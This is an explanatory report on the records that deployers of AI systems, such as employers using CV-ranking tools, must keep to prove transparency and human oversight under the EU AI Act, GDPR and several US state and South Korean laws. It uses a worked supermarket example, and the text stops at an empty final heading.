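# The evidence deployers of AI systems must produce to show transparency and human oversight

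## What deployers have to prove, and to whom

Employers, banks, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, score borrowers, read scans and flag benefit claims. A growing number of laws require these organisations to tell people about it and to keep humans in charge of it. They may later have to prove to an inspector, a judge or a rejected applicant that they did both. The proof consists mostly of records, such as system logs, reviewers' notes, copies of notices, risk assessments, audits and entries in public registers.

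The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) contains one of the most extensive sets of such duties. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies alongside the AI Act. Several US states, New York City and South Korea have their own rules.

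### Basic terms

Article 3 of the AI Act defines deployers and providers, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the definitions in a marked-up copy of the amended text. A **deployer** is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This includes a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI software, but not a parent who asks a chatbot for a birthday menu. The **provider**, in the supermarket's case the software company, is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both. A deployer can also become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one.

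A system is **high-risk** if it falls into one of two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, so the supermarket's ranking tool is normally high-risk. The second covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for some AI-based medical devices. A spam filter is in neither group. The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people.

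**Transparency** means that people know an AI system is involved, for example from a notice on a job application page or a label on a synthetic video. Under Article 50, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they encounter deep fakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, or systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. Article 26 requires further notices for high-risk systems.

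**Human oversight** means that people can understand, question, override or stop the system. For example, a recruiter exercises oversight when she sees the software's ranking, reads the application herself and can move a candidate up the list. The provider has to design the system so that this is possible, and the deployer supplies the people who do it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that enables overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

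### Acting, documenting and having an effect

Suppose the supermarket chain appoints a recruiter to review the software's rankings. The appointment fulfils a duty to act. A rule requiring the chain to put the appointment in writing would impose a duty to document. Neither the appointment nor the written record shows whether the recruiter notices when the software misjudges an applicant. To show that, the chain would need evidence of effect, such as a test in which it places known errors among real applications and counts how many she catches.

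A dated copy of a notice documents that the organisation sent it, but only a check on the recipients can show whether they saw and understood it. An organisation may do everything properly without keeping any records, or keep extensive records while its reviewers approve every output without reading it.

The Omnibus's change to Article 4, on AI literacy, affects what organisations have to prove. The old wording obliged providers and deployers "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, which suggested that these people had to know enough. Under the new wording, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Training sessions and materials suited to the staff and the system now seem to be adequate proof, and test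 scores seem optional. The softer wording helps deployers of high-risk systems less, because Article 26 separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 sets out the main duties of deployers of high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus did not change its wording. The table covers eleven of the article's twelve paragraphs and omits paragraph 3, which imposes no duty. The full text is in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

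| Paragraph | What the deployer must do | Record that the paragraph names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions for use | None |
| 2 | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | None |
| 4 | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | None |
| 5 | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, suspend use if a risk appears | None |
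| 6 | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Logs |
| 7 | As an employer, inform workers' representatives and affected workers before use | None |
| 8 | As a public authority, comply with registration duties and avoid unregistered systems | Entry in the EU database |
| 9 | Use the provider's information for the data protection impact assessment, where the GDPR or the police data directive requires one | The assessment |
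| 10 | In police searches that identify suspects from, for example, recorded footage, obtain authorisation and limit each use | Authorisation request, police file, annual report |
| 11 | Tell people that an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them | None |
| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities | None |

Four of the eleven paragraphs in Article 26 mention a record. Paragraphs 8 and 10 concern public authorities and police investigations, and paragraph 9 only refers to an assessment required by data protection law. The log is therefore the only record that Article 26 itself requires the supermarket chain to keep, and the software generates it automatically. The article does not require the chain to write down who reviewed an application, what that person looked at, or why she accepted the ranking. It requires the chain to inform applicants and workers, but not to keep a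 copy of what it told them.

Paragraph 3 helps to explain the gap, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A small clinic and a national tax office can hardly organise review in the same way, so a single prescribed form would suit few deployers. But this means each deployer must work out for itself what would convince a sceptical outsider. For paragraph 2, that might be a list of named overseers with their training records, a written instruction that lets them reject an output, and workload figures that show they have time to do so.

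Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated Act, obliges providers to keep documentation and to demonstrate on request that their systems conform. Article 26 has no equivalent sentence for deployers, only the duty to cooperate, which gives some support to the argument that deployers need no documents beyond those the law names. But a deployer without records would have little to show an authority that asked how it assigned oversight or monitored the system. If the deployer decides how and why the system processes personal data, as an employer does with job applications, Article 5 of the GDPR already requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance with that law's principles.

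Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must cover six elements, including the people likely to be affected, the risks to them and the oversight measures. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed template. Because the assessment describes oversight that the deployer has yet to put into practice, it cannot show that the oversight works.

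The amended Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26. These guidelines could settle some questions that deployers must now decide on their own.

### Who may ask for proof

The **market surveillance authority** is the national body that enforces the AI Act. It can require documents and information and carry out inspections, and for most deployers it is the most likely source of a formal request. The Commission's AI Office takes its place for certain systems, chiefly those developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose AI model they run on, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office has jurisdiction over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group, so a supermarket that buys an assistant from a large AI developer still answers to the national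 authority.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the deployer where necessary. They can also approach the deployer directly if another law gives them that power. Data protection authorities have their own investigative powers under the GDPR and can order an organisation to hand over information about its use of personal data. A deployer may therefore receive requests from two or three authorities about the same hiring tool, each with different questions.

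The AI Act leaves other judicial remedies open to anyone who believes that a deployer has broken it, and in some Member States a court may impose the fine. A judge can also examine the same logs and review notes in a hiring discrimination claim brought under a different law.

**Workers' representatives** are entitled to less. Article 26 requires the employer to inform them before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, but gives them no right to inspect logs or test results. National law and collective agreements may give them more rights, and the AI Act expressly permits rules more favourable to workers.

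**Affected people** can ask for an explanation. Article 86, as described in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant gets this explanation but not the file. Even so, the chain can hardly explain a decision accurately months later unless somebody recorded the reasons. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can also complain to the market surveillance authority.

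### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 or Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion can therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million faces a fine of at most €600,000.

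Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for smaller firms. A deployer that writes its review notes the week before an inspection and presents them as written at the time of the review may therefore add a second infringement to the first.

Articles 4 and 27 are not on the list of provisions that carry the €15 million fine, but Member States must lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. The AI Office can also fine the operators under its supervision for breaching provisions outside the list. Each Member State decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined.

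Records can also affect the size of a fine. Authorities must consider, where appropriate, the technical and organisational measures the deployer had in place, its cooperation, and whether it reported the infringement itself. Where personal data are involved, the deployer can also be fined under Article 83 of the GDPR, up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for failures such as a missing impact assessment, and up to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the law's basic principles or of people's rights. Authorities setting a fine under the AI Act must take into account fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

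### When the duties apply

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy (Article 4) and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by providers whose systems were on the market before August |
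| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Articles 26 and 27, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Article 26, for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

One tool can fall under two of these dates. *EU AI Act compliance deadlines* gives the example of CV-screening software that also talks to candidates through a chatbot. The transparency rules have applied to the chatbot since August 2026, and the high-risk rules will apply to the screening from December 2027. Enforcement has begun for the parts already in force, which include AI literacy, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* points out. Only the providers' marking duty was extended to 2 December 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that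 other transparency duties, such as those of deployers who create deep fakes, were not extended.

Article 26 will not cover some deployers even in 2027 or 2028. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model take the date of the first unit. A company that buys an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 may therefore have no duties under Article 26, while a competitor with a newer product has all of them. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a group of products that Article 26 does not cover.

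Many guides still give the old timetable. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk regime for deployers, and The DPO Centre's *EU AI Act high risk draft guidelines* gives the same date for many high-risk rules. Both were correct when they were written, and academic papers from the first half of 2026 may also give the old date. A deployer that has heard only of the postponement may make the opposite mistake and assume that it has until December 2027 for everything, but its duties under Article 50 have applied since August 2026.

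## Working out which duties apply and what would prove each one

Article 26 names few records, so a deployer has to draw up its own list of what to keep. It first lists the AI systems it uses, then determines its role for each one and classifies the system. It must do this before it can write down every duty next to the record that would prove compliance.

The supermarket chain buys a CV-ranking tool from a software company, receives 12,000 applications a year and has three recruiters review the rankings. The tool scores each CV against the job advertisement and ranks the applicants. The recruiters decide whom to invite and can move anyone up or down. Each recruiter handles about 4,000 applications a year, or 18 per working day if they work 220 days. At ten minutes per application, that takes three hours a day. An inspector can do the same calculation, so the chain should do it before claiming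 that somebody reads every application.

### Listing the systems in use

Deployers need an inventory of their AI systems to tell which ones have duties attached, although Article 26 does not require one. They often mistakenly list only products bought as AI. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a guide for US employers, recommends including AI features embedded in broader software and vendor platforms. These features often arrive in an update, long after the purchasing department approved the product.

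Contracts, release notes and administrator settings show most of these features. Asking the recruiters may reveal others, such as a general chatbot that somebody pastes CVs into. Each entry should give the product and version, the feature, the vendor, the decisions it affects, the people and places concerned, a responsible employee and the date of the last check. Listing features separately makes sense because one product can contain both a high-risk ranking function and a harmless scheduling assistant.

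The supermarket chain expected to find one system, but its recruitment software contains four more AI features: a CV converter, a job-advert writer, a search tool for finding candidates online and a chatbot for applicants.

### Deployer, provider or both

The chain is the deployer of all five features, and the software company is the provider. If the chain had built the ranking tool itself, it would be both provider and deployer of that tool. Article 25 sets out three ways a deployer of someone else's system can become its provider, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows what the Omnibus added to the article.

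**Rebranding.** A deployer that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, even if it has not modified the system. The chain would become a provider if it offered the ranking tool to its franchise stores under its own brand. Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, so the file should include the contract. It is less clear whether putting the chain's logo on a careers page that runs the vendor's tool would be enough. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

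A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the ranking model on the chain's past hiring decisions could well qualify if the vendor had not planned for it, but adjusting a weighting within the limits set by the instructions for use should not.

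**A new purpose.** The last case concerns a system that was not high-risk until the deployer gave it a high-risk use, for example by having a general-purpose writing assistant rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deem a vendor that presents its system as suitable for a broad range of tasks, without consistently excluding high-risk ones, to intend those uses as well. On that reading, an assistant presented this way was high-risk from the start, the chain has not changed its purpose, and the vendor remains the provider. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not help a vendor whose advertising promotes that use. The chain should therefore keep dated copies of the terms, instructions and sales material it relied on.

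A deployer that becomes a provider takes on the provider's obligations under Article 16. It must have technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, and keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It would be presumed to comply if it met an official European standard, but only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

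The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help expressly includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that uses a general assistant to rank applicants despite such a specification may therefore have all the duties of a provider without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. Most employers would be sensible to ban such uses in writing and enforce the ban through access settings.

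Other laws define deployers differently. In Colorado, a company that builds a tool purely for internal use is a deployer but not a developer.

### Classifying each system

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded both reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy nevertheless expects authorities to start from the guidelines, and advises any organisation that departs from them to keep its reasons on file.

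An employer's AI tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, according to the European Commission. Classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose falls within a use listed in Annex III, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can hardly be a reason to treat them as low-risk.

Human involvement can matter indirectly, because the Act exempts systems that do only minor work around a human decision. Article 6(3) lists four such cases:

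- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task, such as indexing files

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. Scoring or ranking applicants is a value judgement, so it is more than a narrow procedural task. A system that produces a specific recommendation on a case also does more than prepare the decision.

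None of these exemptions covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their likely performance at work. Predicting from a CV who will do well in a job is normally profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the chain's tool. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, rankings and labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can review and override the results, but the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The Commission classifies it as high-risk. The draft also helps with the chain's other features:

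| Feature | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranking | High-risk | It evaluates candidates and influences who advances |
| CV converter that feeds the ranking | Part of the high-risk system | Exemptions do not cover components that feed outputs with a material influence on decisions |
| Job-advert writer | Exempt | It only turns tasks and requirements set by a recruiter into text |
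| Candidate search | High-risk | It filters people and produces a shortlist |
| Applicant chatbot | Not high-risk if it only answers questions | It would become high-risk if it scored applicants' answers |

An update can change these results. If the tool that writes job adverts began to suggest the required qualifications, the Commission would no longer exempt it. The classification record therefore needs a version number and a date, as well as the reason for the classification.

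The provider, not the deployer, decides whether an exemption applies, and the authorities supervise that decision. A deployer that relies on an exemption should ask for the provider's reasoning in writing and check that it matches how staff use the feature. It might not match if, for instance, the chain's recruiters have started using a document-sorting function to set weaker applications aside.

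### What other governments require

An employer with applicants in several countries or states needs more rows in its table, because the same review by the same three recruiters can have quite different legal effects in each place.

**Colorado** replaced its AI law before it took effect. The legislature passed the first version in 2024 with a start date in February 2026, then moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start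 date.

The Colorado law applies when the output of an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision, for example about a job, a loan or a home. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, which ranking can do. As in the EU, having a human make the final decision does not exempt the tool. The employer must give notice before it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how the person can obtain more information, correct wrong data and request a human review. Since most of the chain's 12,000 applicants will not get a job, it would send these explanations routinely.

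The employer owes human review on request only as far as is commercially reasonable, but the definition of that review is unusually precise. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result. The employer could keep a record for each element, though it is much harder to prove that a reviewer did not default to the output than that they attended a course.

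Colorado also imposes a general duty to keep proof of compliance, which Article 26 lacks. For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The law gives version identifiers and change logs as examples.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, but they were still an interim draft in October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a promise that does not bind future enforcement. The objection is fair, so an employer that hires in Colorado should plan to comply by January 2027.

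**California** has two sets of rules. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start to apply on the same day as Colorado's law, cover only businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology falls outside that definition if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The three recruiters could therefore take the ranking tool outside these rules by doing all of this, but their review records would have to show that they did. Where the rules do apply, the business must give notice before use, answer requests for information and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

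California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, also cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, so they apply even though recruiters are involved. Employers must keep applications and data from automated decision systems for four years.

Since 1 January 2026, **Illinois** has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using postcodes as a proxy for them. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for purposes such as hiring and promotion. The state postponed its detailed rules on these notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, and by 16 June 2026 had not fixed when employers must give them or what they must contain. Meanwhile, an employer can keep dated copies of a simple notice and collect the information about vendors and data that the draft rules would require. Because the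 prohibition concerns effects, the employer also needs figures on how the tool treats different groups, not just proof of good intentions.

**South Korea's** AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and treats recruitment tools as "high-impact" AI if they significantly affect people's rights. Its main duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must tell users about high-impact AI in advance, manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep documents showing these measures. A company that buys a tool only for its own hiring looks more like a user, so most of the documents would come from its vendor. In the EU, the same company would have its own duties as a deployer.

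| Law | Start date | What the organisation must produce or keep | Retention period in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | Logs, notices to workers and applicants, explanations on request | At least six months for logs; none for the rest |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome, records demonstrating compliance | At least three years after the decision |
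| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, answers to access and opt-out requests | At least 24 months for requests and answers |
| California employment regulations | 1 October 2025 | Applications, personnel records, data from automated decision systems | Four years |
| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Notice to users and, for high-impact AI, documents on safety measures (AI businesses) | None in the Act itself |

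New York City requires a published bias audit for some hiring tools. From 1 October 2027, Connecticut will require written notices about automated employment decisions. These notices must include the tool's trade name, purpose and data sources.

### The supermarket chain's table

The chain, which hires only in the EU, can now fill in its table for the ranking tool, assuming that Article 26 applies to the tool. Article 26 cannot apply to it before 2 December 2027, but the GDPR and AI literacy duties already apply.

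| Duty | Proof | Owner | Source of the record | Retention period | Who may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use (Art. 26(1)) | Dated instructions and a copy of the settings in use | HR systems manager | Vendor; administrator settings | Period of use plus three years | Market surveillance authority |
| Assign competent overseers (Art. 26(2)) | Written appointments, training records, workload figures | Head of recruitment | Personnel files; recruitment software | Period of use plus three years | Market surveillance authority |
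| Use relevant, representative input data (Art. 26(4)) | List of CV fields and job criteria sent to the tool, with results of checks | Head of recruitment | Recruitment software | Period of use plus three years | Market surveillance authority |
| Monitor the tool and report risks (Art. 26(5)) | Monthly check reports, incident reports, messages to the vendor | HR systems manager | Chain's own checks; recruiters' reports | Period of use plus three years | Market surveillance authority |
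| Keep logs (Art. 26(6)) | Complete, readable log export | IT department | The tool, on the vendor's servers | At least six months | Market surveillance and data protection authorities; courts |
| Inform workers (Art. 26(7)) | Dated notice to staff and their representatives | HR director | Staff intranet; letters | Period of use plus three years | Market surveillance authority; courts |
| Inform applicants (Art. 26(11)) | Each version of the notice, with dates and place of display | Head of recruitment | Careers website | Period of use plus three years | Market surveillance authority; courts |
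| Explain decisions on request (Art. 86) | Review record and copy of the reply | Recruiter in charge of the case | Recruitment software | Until the period for legal claims ends | Applicant (explanation only); authorities; courts |
| Assess data protection risks (GDPR, Art. 35) | Data protection impact assessment | Privacy manager | Chain's own analysis; vendor documents | Period of use plus three years | Data protection authority |
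| Support AI literacy (Art. 4) | Training materials and attendance lists | HR director | Training system | Period of use plus three years | Market surveillance authority |

The AI Act sets only one of these retention periods, the minimum for logs, and the chain chose the others. It can easily keep notices and instructions for a long time, but review records contain applicants' personal data, which the GDPR does not allow it to keep longer than necessary. The chain therefore tied the retention period for these records to the time limit for legal claims, such as discrimination claims, which differs between Member States.

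The source column shows a weakness in the log row. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep logs only as far as they are under its control, and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the contract should state who keeps them, for how long, and how quickly the chain can get a copy. Otherwise the chain may find out during an investigation that it cannot get its most important record.

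The chain also notes which duties it has left out and why. As a private retailer, it need not register its use of this tool or complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. If it later opened stores in Colorado, it would have to add the notice before use, the 30-day disclosure and the human review on request. It would also have to keep records that prove compliance, including any logs needed, for at least three years after each decision.

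## Assessments and supplier documents needed before first use

Before the supermarket chain runs the first CV through the ranking tool, it should have two of the documents in its table: the vendor's instructions for use and its own data protection impact assessment. The assessment depends heavily on the instructions, because the chain can hardly judge the tool's risks without knowing its accuracy and limits.

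### What the provider must disclose

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns each item in the article into questions for companies that build recruitment software. The table adapts some of these questions to the chain's tool.

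| What the instructions must contain | What the chain should find out |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Who answers urgent questions, and who supplies the underlying model? |
| Intended purpose | For which jobs and decisions did the vendor design the ranking? |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | What did the vendor count as a correct ranking? |
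| Foreseeable uses and misuses that create risks | What should recruiters do with a CV unlike those the vendor tested? |
| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Does the tool make more mistakes with some applicants than with others? |
| Input data specifications, when appropriate | Which languages, file formats and layouts can it read? |
| Help with explaining and interpreting the output, where applicable | Does a score of 81 mean anything different from a score of 79? |
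| Changes planned in advance | Which updates are coming, and how will they affect performance? |
| Human oversight measures | What must recruiters see, and what must they be able to change? |
| Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | How often does the vendor update the tool? |
| Ways to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | Can the chain read the logs without the vendor's help? |

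The vendor has to give figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", so it may leave them out. Punzi and colleagues recommend that the vendor disclose any such omission in the instructions. The chain should also insist on a written reason, because a good overall figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 10,800 of the 12,000 applications are in the national language and 1,200 are in other languages. If the tool misjudges 5% of the first group and 25% of the second, it makes 840 errors (540 plus 300). The vendor can truthfully advertise 93% accuracy, although the error rate is five times as high for applicants who write in other languages.

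The word "accuracy" also needs a definition. It could mean that the tool agrees with past recruiters, who may have been biased, or that it predicts who does well in the job. The chain should therefore ask for the metric, the test data, the test date and the version tested.

The provider must also draw up technical documentation, which covers the system's design and testing in far more detail than the instructions. It is for authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, and the Act gives an ordinary deployer no general right to see it. A deployer that wants more than the instructions has to negotiate for it.

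Article 13 will apply to the ranking tool from December 2027 at the earliest, so a company that buys the tool in 2026 cannot yet rely on the article. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit the article's requirements where product law protects people equally well. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

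### The instructions as a yardstick

Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so a document written by a private company partly defines their legal duty. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every CV before rejecting an applicant, the chain breaches the article when they read only the top fifty. If the instructions call for twenty minutes per application, each recruiter needs six hours a day instead of three to review 18 applications. The chain should calculate this time before it signs, while it can still negotiate or choose another product.

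The deployer must also monitor the system according to the instructions. The intended purpose stated there determines whether the system's input data are relevant and representative. A vendor may be tempted to write very demanding instructions, because they shift responsibility to the deployer if something goes wrong.

A deployer may have to stop using a system even if it has followed the instructions. Article 26, in the text published by the European Commission, applies when a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If the chain noticed that the tool consistently ranked people with career breaks lower, it would have to stop using the tool, even if the manual allowed that use.

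Vague instructions, such as "users should apply appropriate judgement when reviewing results", are almost impossible to breach, but it is just as hard to prove that anyone followed them. The chain should ask the vendor specific questions in writing and keep the answers. If the answers do not help, it can write its own rule, record the reasons and send the rule to the vendor for comment.

If the instructions do not explain how to treat nearly identical scores, the chain could run the same 200 CVs through the tool twice. If many scores move by up to four points between the runs, it could instruct recruiters to treat applicants within four points of each other as equal. An inspector can check such a rule, so the chain has to follow it. The chain cannot use the rule to extend the tool to purposes that the vendor excluded. If the vendor refuses to answer a question that matters to applicants,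 it is safer not to use the feature.

### Contract terms

Article 25(4) obliges the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its own suppliers what information, technical access and other help they will give it. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The article does not give the provider's customers a similar agreement, so the chain has to negotiate its own. It asks for the following terms, with time limits of its own choosing:

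- **Logs:** The vendor delivers a complete, readable export within five working days of a request. It deletes nothing at the end of the contract until the chain has confirmed that it has a copy.
- **Model changes:** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change that could affect rankings, including a change to a model supplied by another company. The notice contains the new version number and test results from before and after the change. For urgent fixes, the vendor may give notice on the same day.
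- **Investigations:** The vendor names a contact, answers questions from the chain or an authority in writing within ten working days, and preserves the relevant logs and, where it can, the version that produced the disputed ranking.
- **Known faults:** The vendor reports faults discovered at other customers if they could affect the chain's applicants.
- **Testing:** The chain may submit invented CVs and keep the results, even if the standard terms of service prohibit testing.
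- **Suppliers:** The vendor obtains matching commitments from the company that supplies its model.

Notice of changes also matters legally, because a significant design change can bring an older tool within Article 26. Without notice, the chain might not realise that the article now applies.

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for agreements between providers and their suppliers, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. They mention two existing sets of clauses, one from an EU-supported group on public procurement of AI and one from the Society for Computers & Law. A small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract anyway. It can still keep the vendor's refusals on file, compare competing products on these points and export the logs itself each month.

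### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The amended Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out this assessment for any Annex III system except those used in critical infrastructure. Other private companies must do so only for the credit and insurance uses. A public hospital must therefore assess its ranking tool, but a supermarket that uses the same tool does not have to. The article does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a scanner.

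*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper on the website of the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, among other things. The hiring example supports the criticism of scope, because a town library that fills two posts a year with the tool must assess its effects on applicants' rights, while a private chain that ranks 12,000 people need not. On safeguards, the Act's recitals suggest involving affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it.

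The hospital may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one the provider carried out, but a provider's general assessment will rarely describe the hospital's own applicants and procedures. If any of the six required elements changes during use, the hospital must update the information.

The hospital must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval. The only exception to notification is for systems that an authority has allowed onto the market without the usual conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

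The official template that goes with the notification is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the AI Office prepared it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Comments are open until 15 January 2027. An accompanying explanatory notice covers who must carry out the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission also plans an online version that deployers can fill in.

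Deployers will have to use the final version, but the draft follows the order of Article 27, so a hospital can collect its material under the six headings now and transfer it later. Unofficial tools can also help. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* divides the work into five phases and is mainly for public authorities. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

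### Reusing the data protection impact assessment

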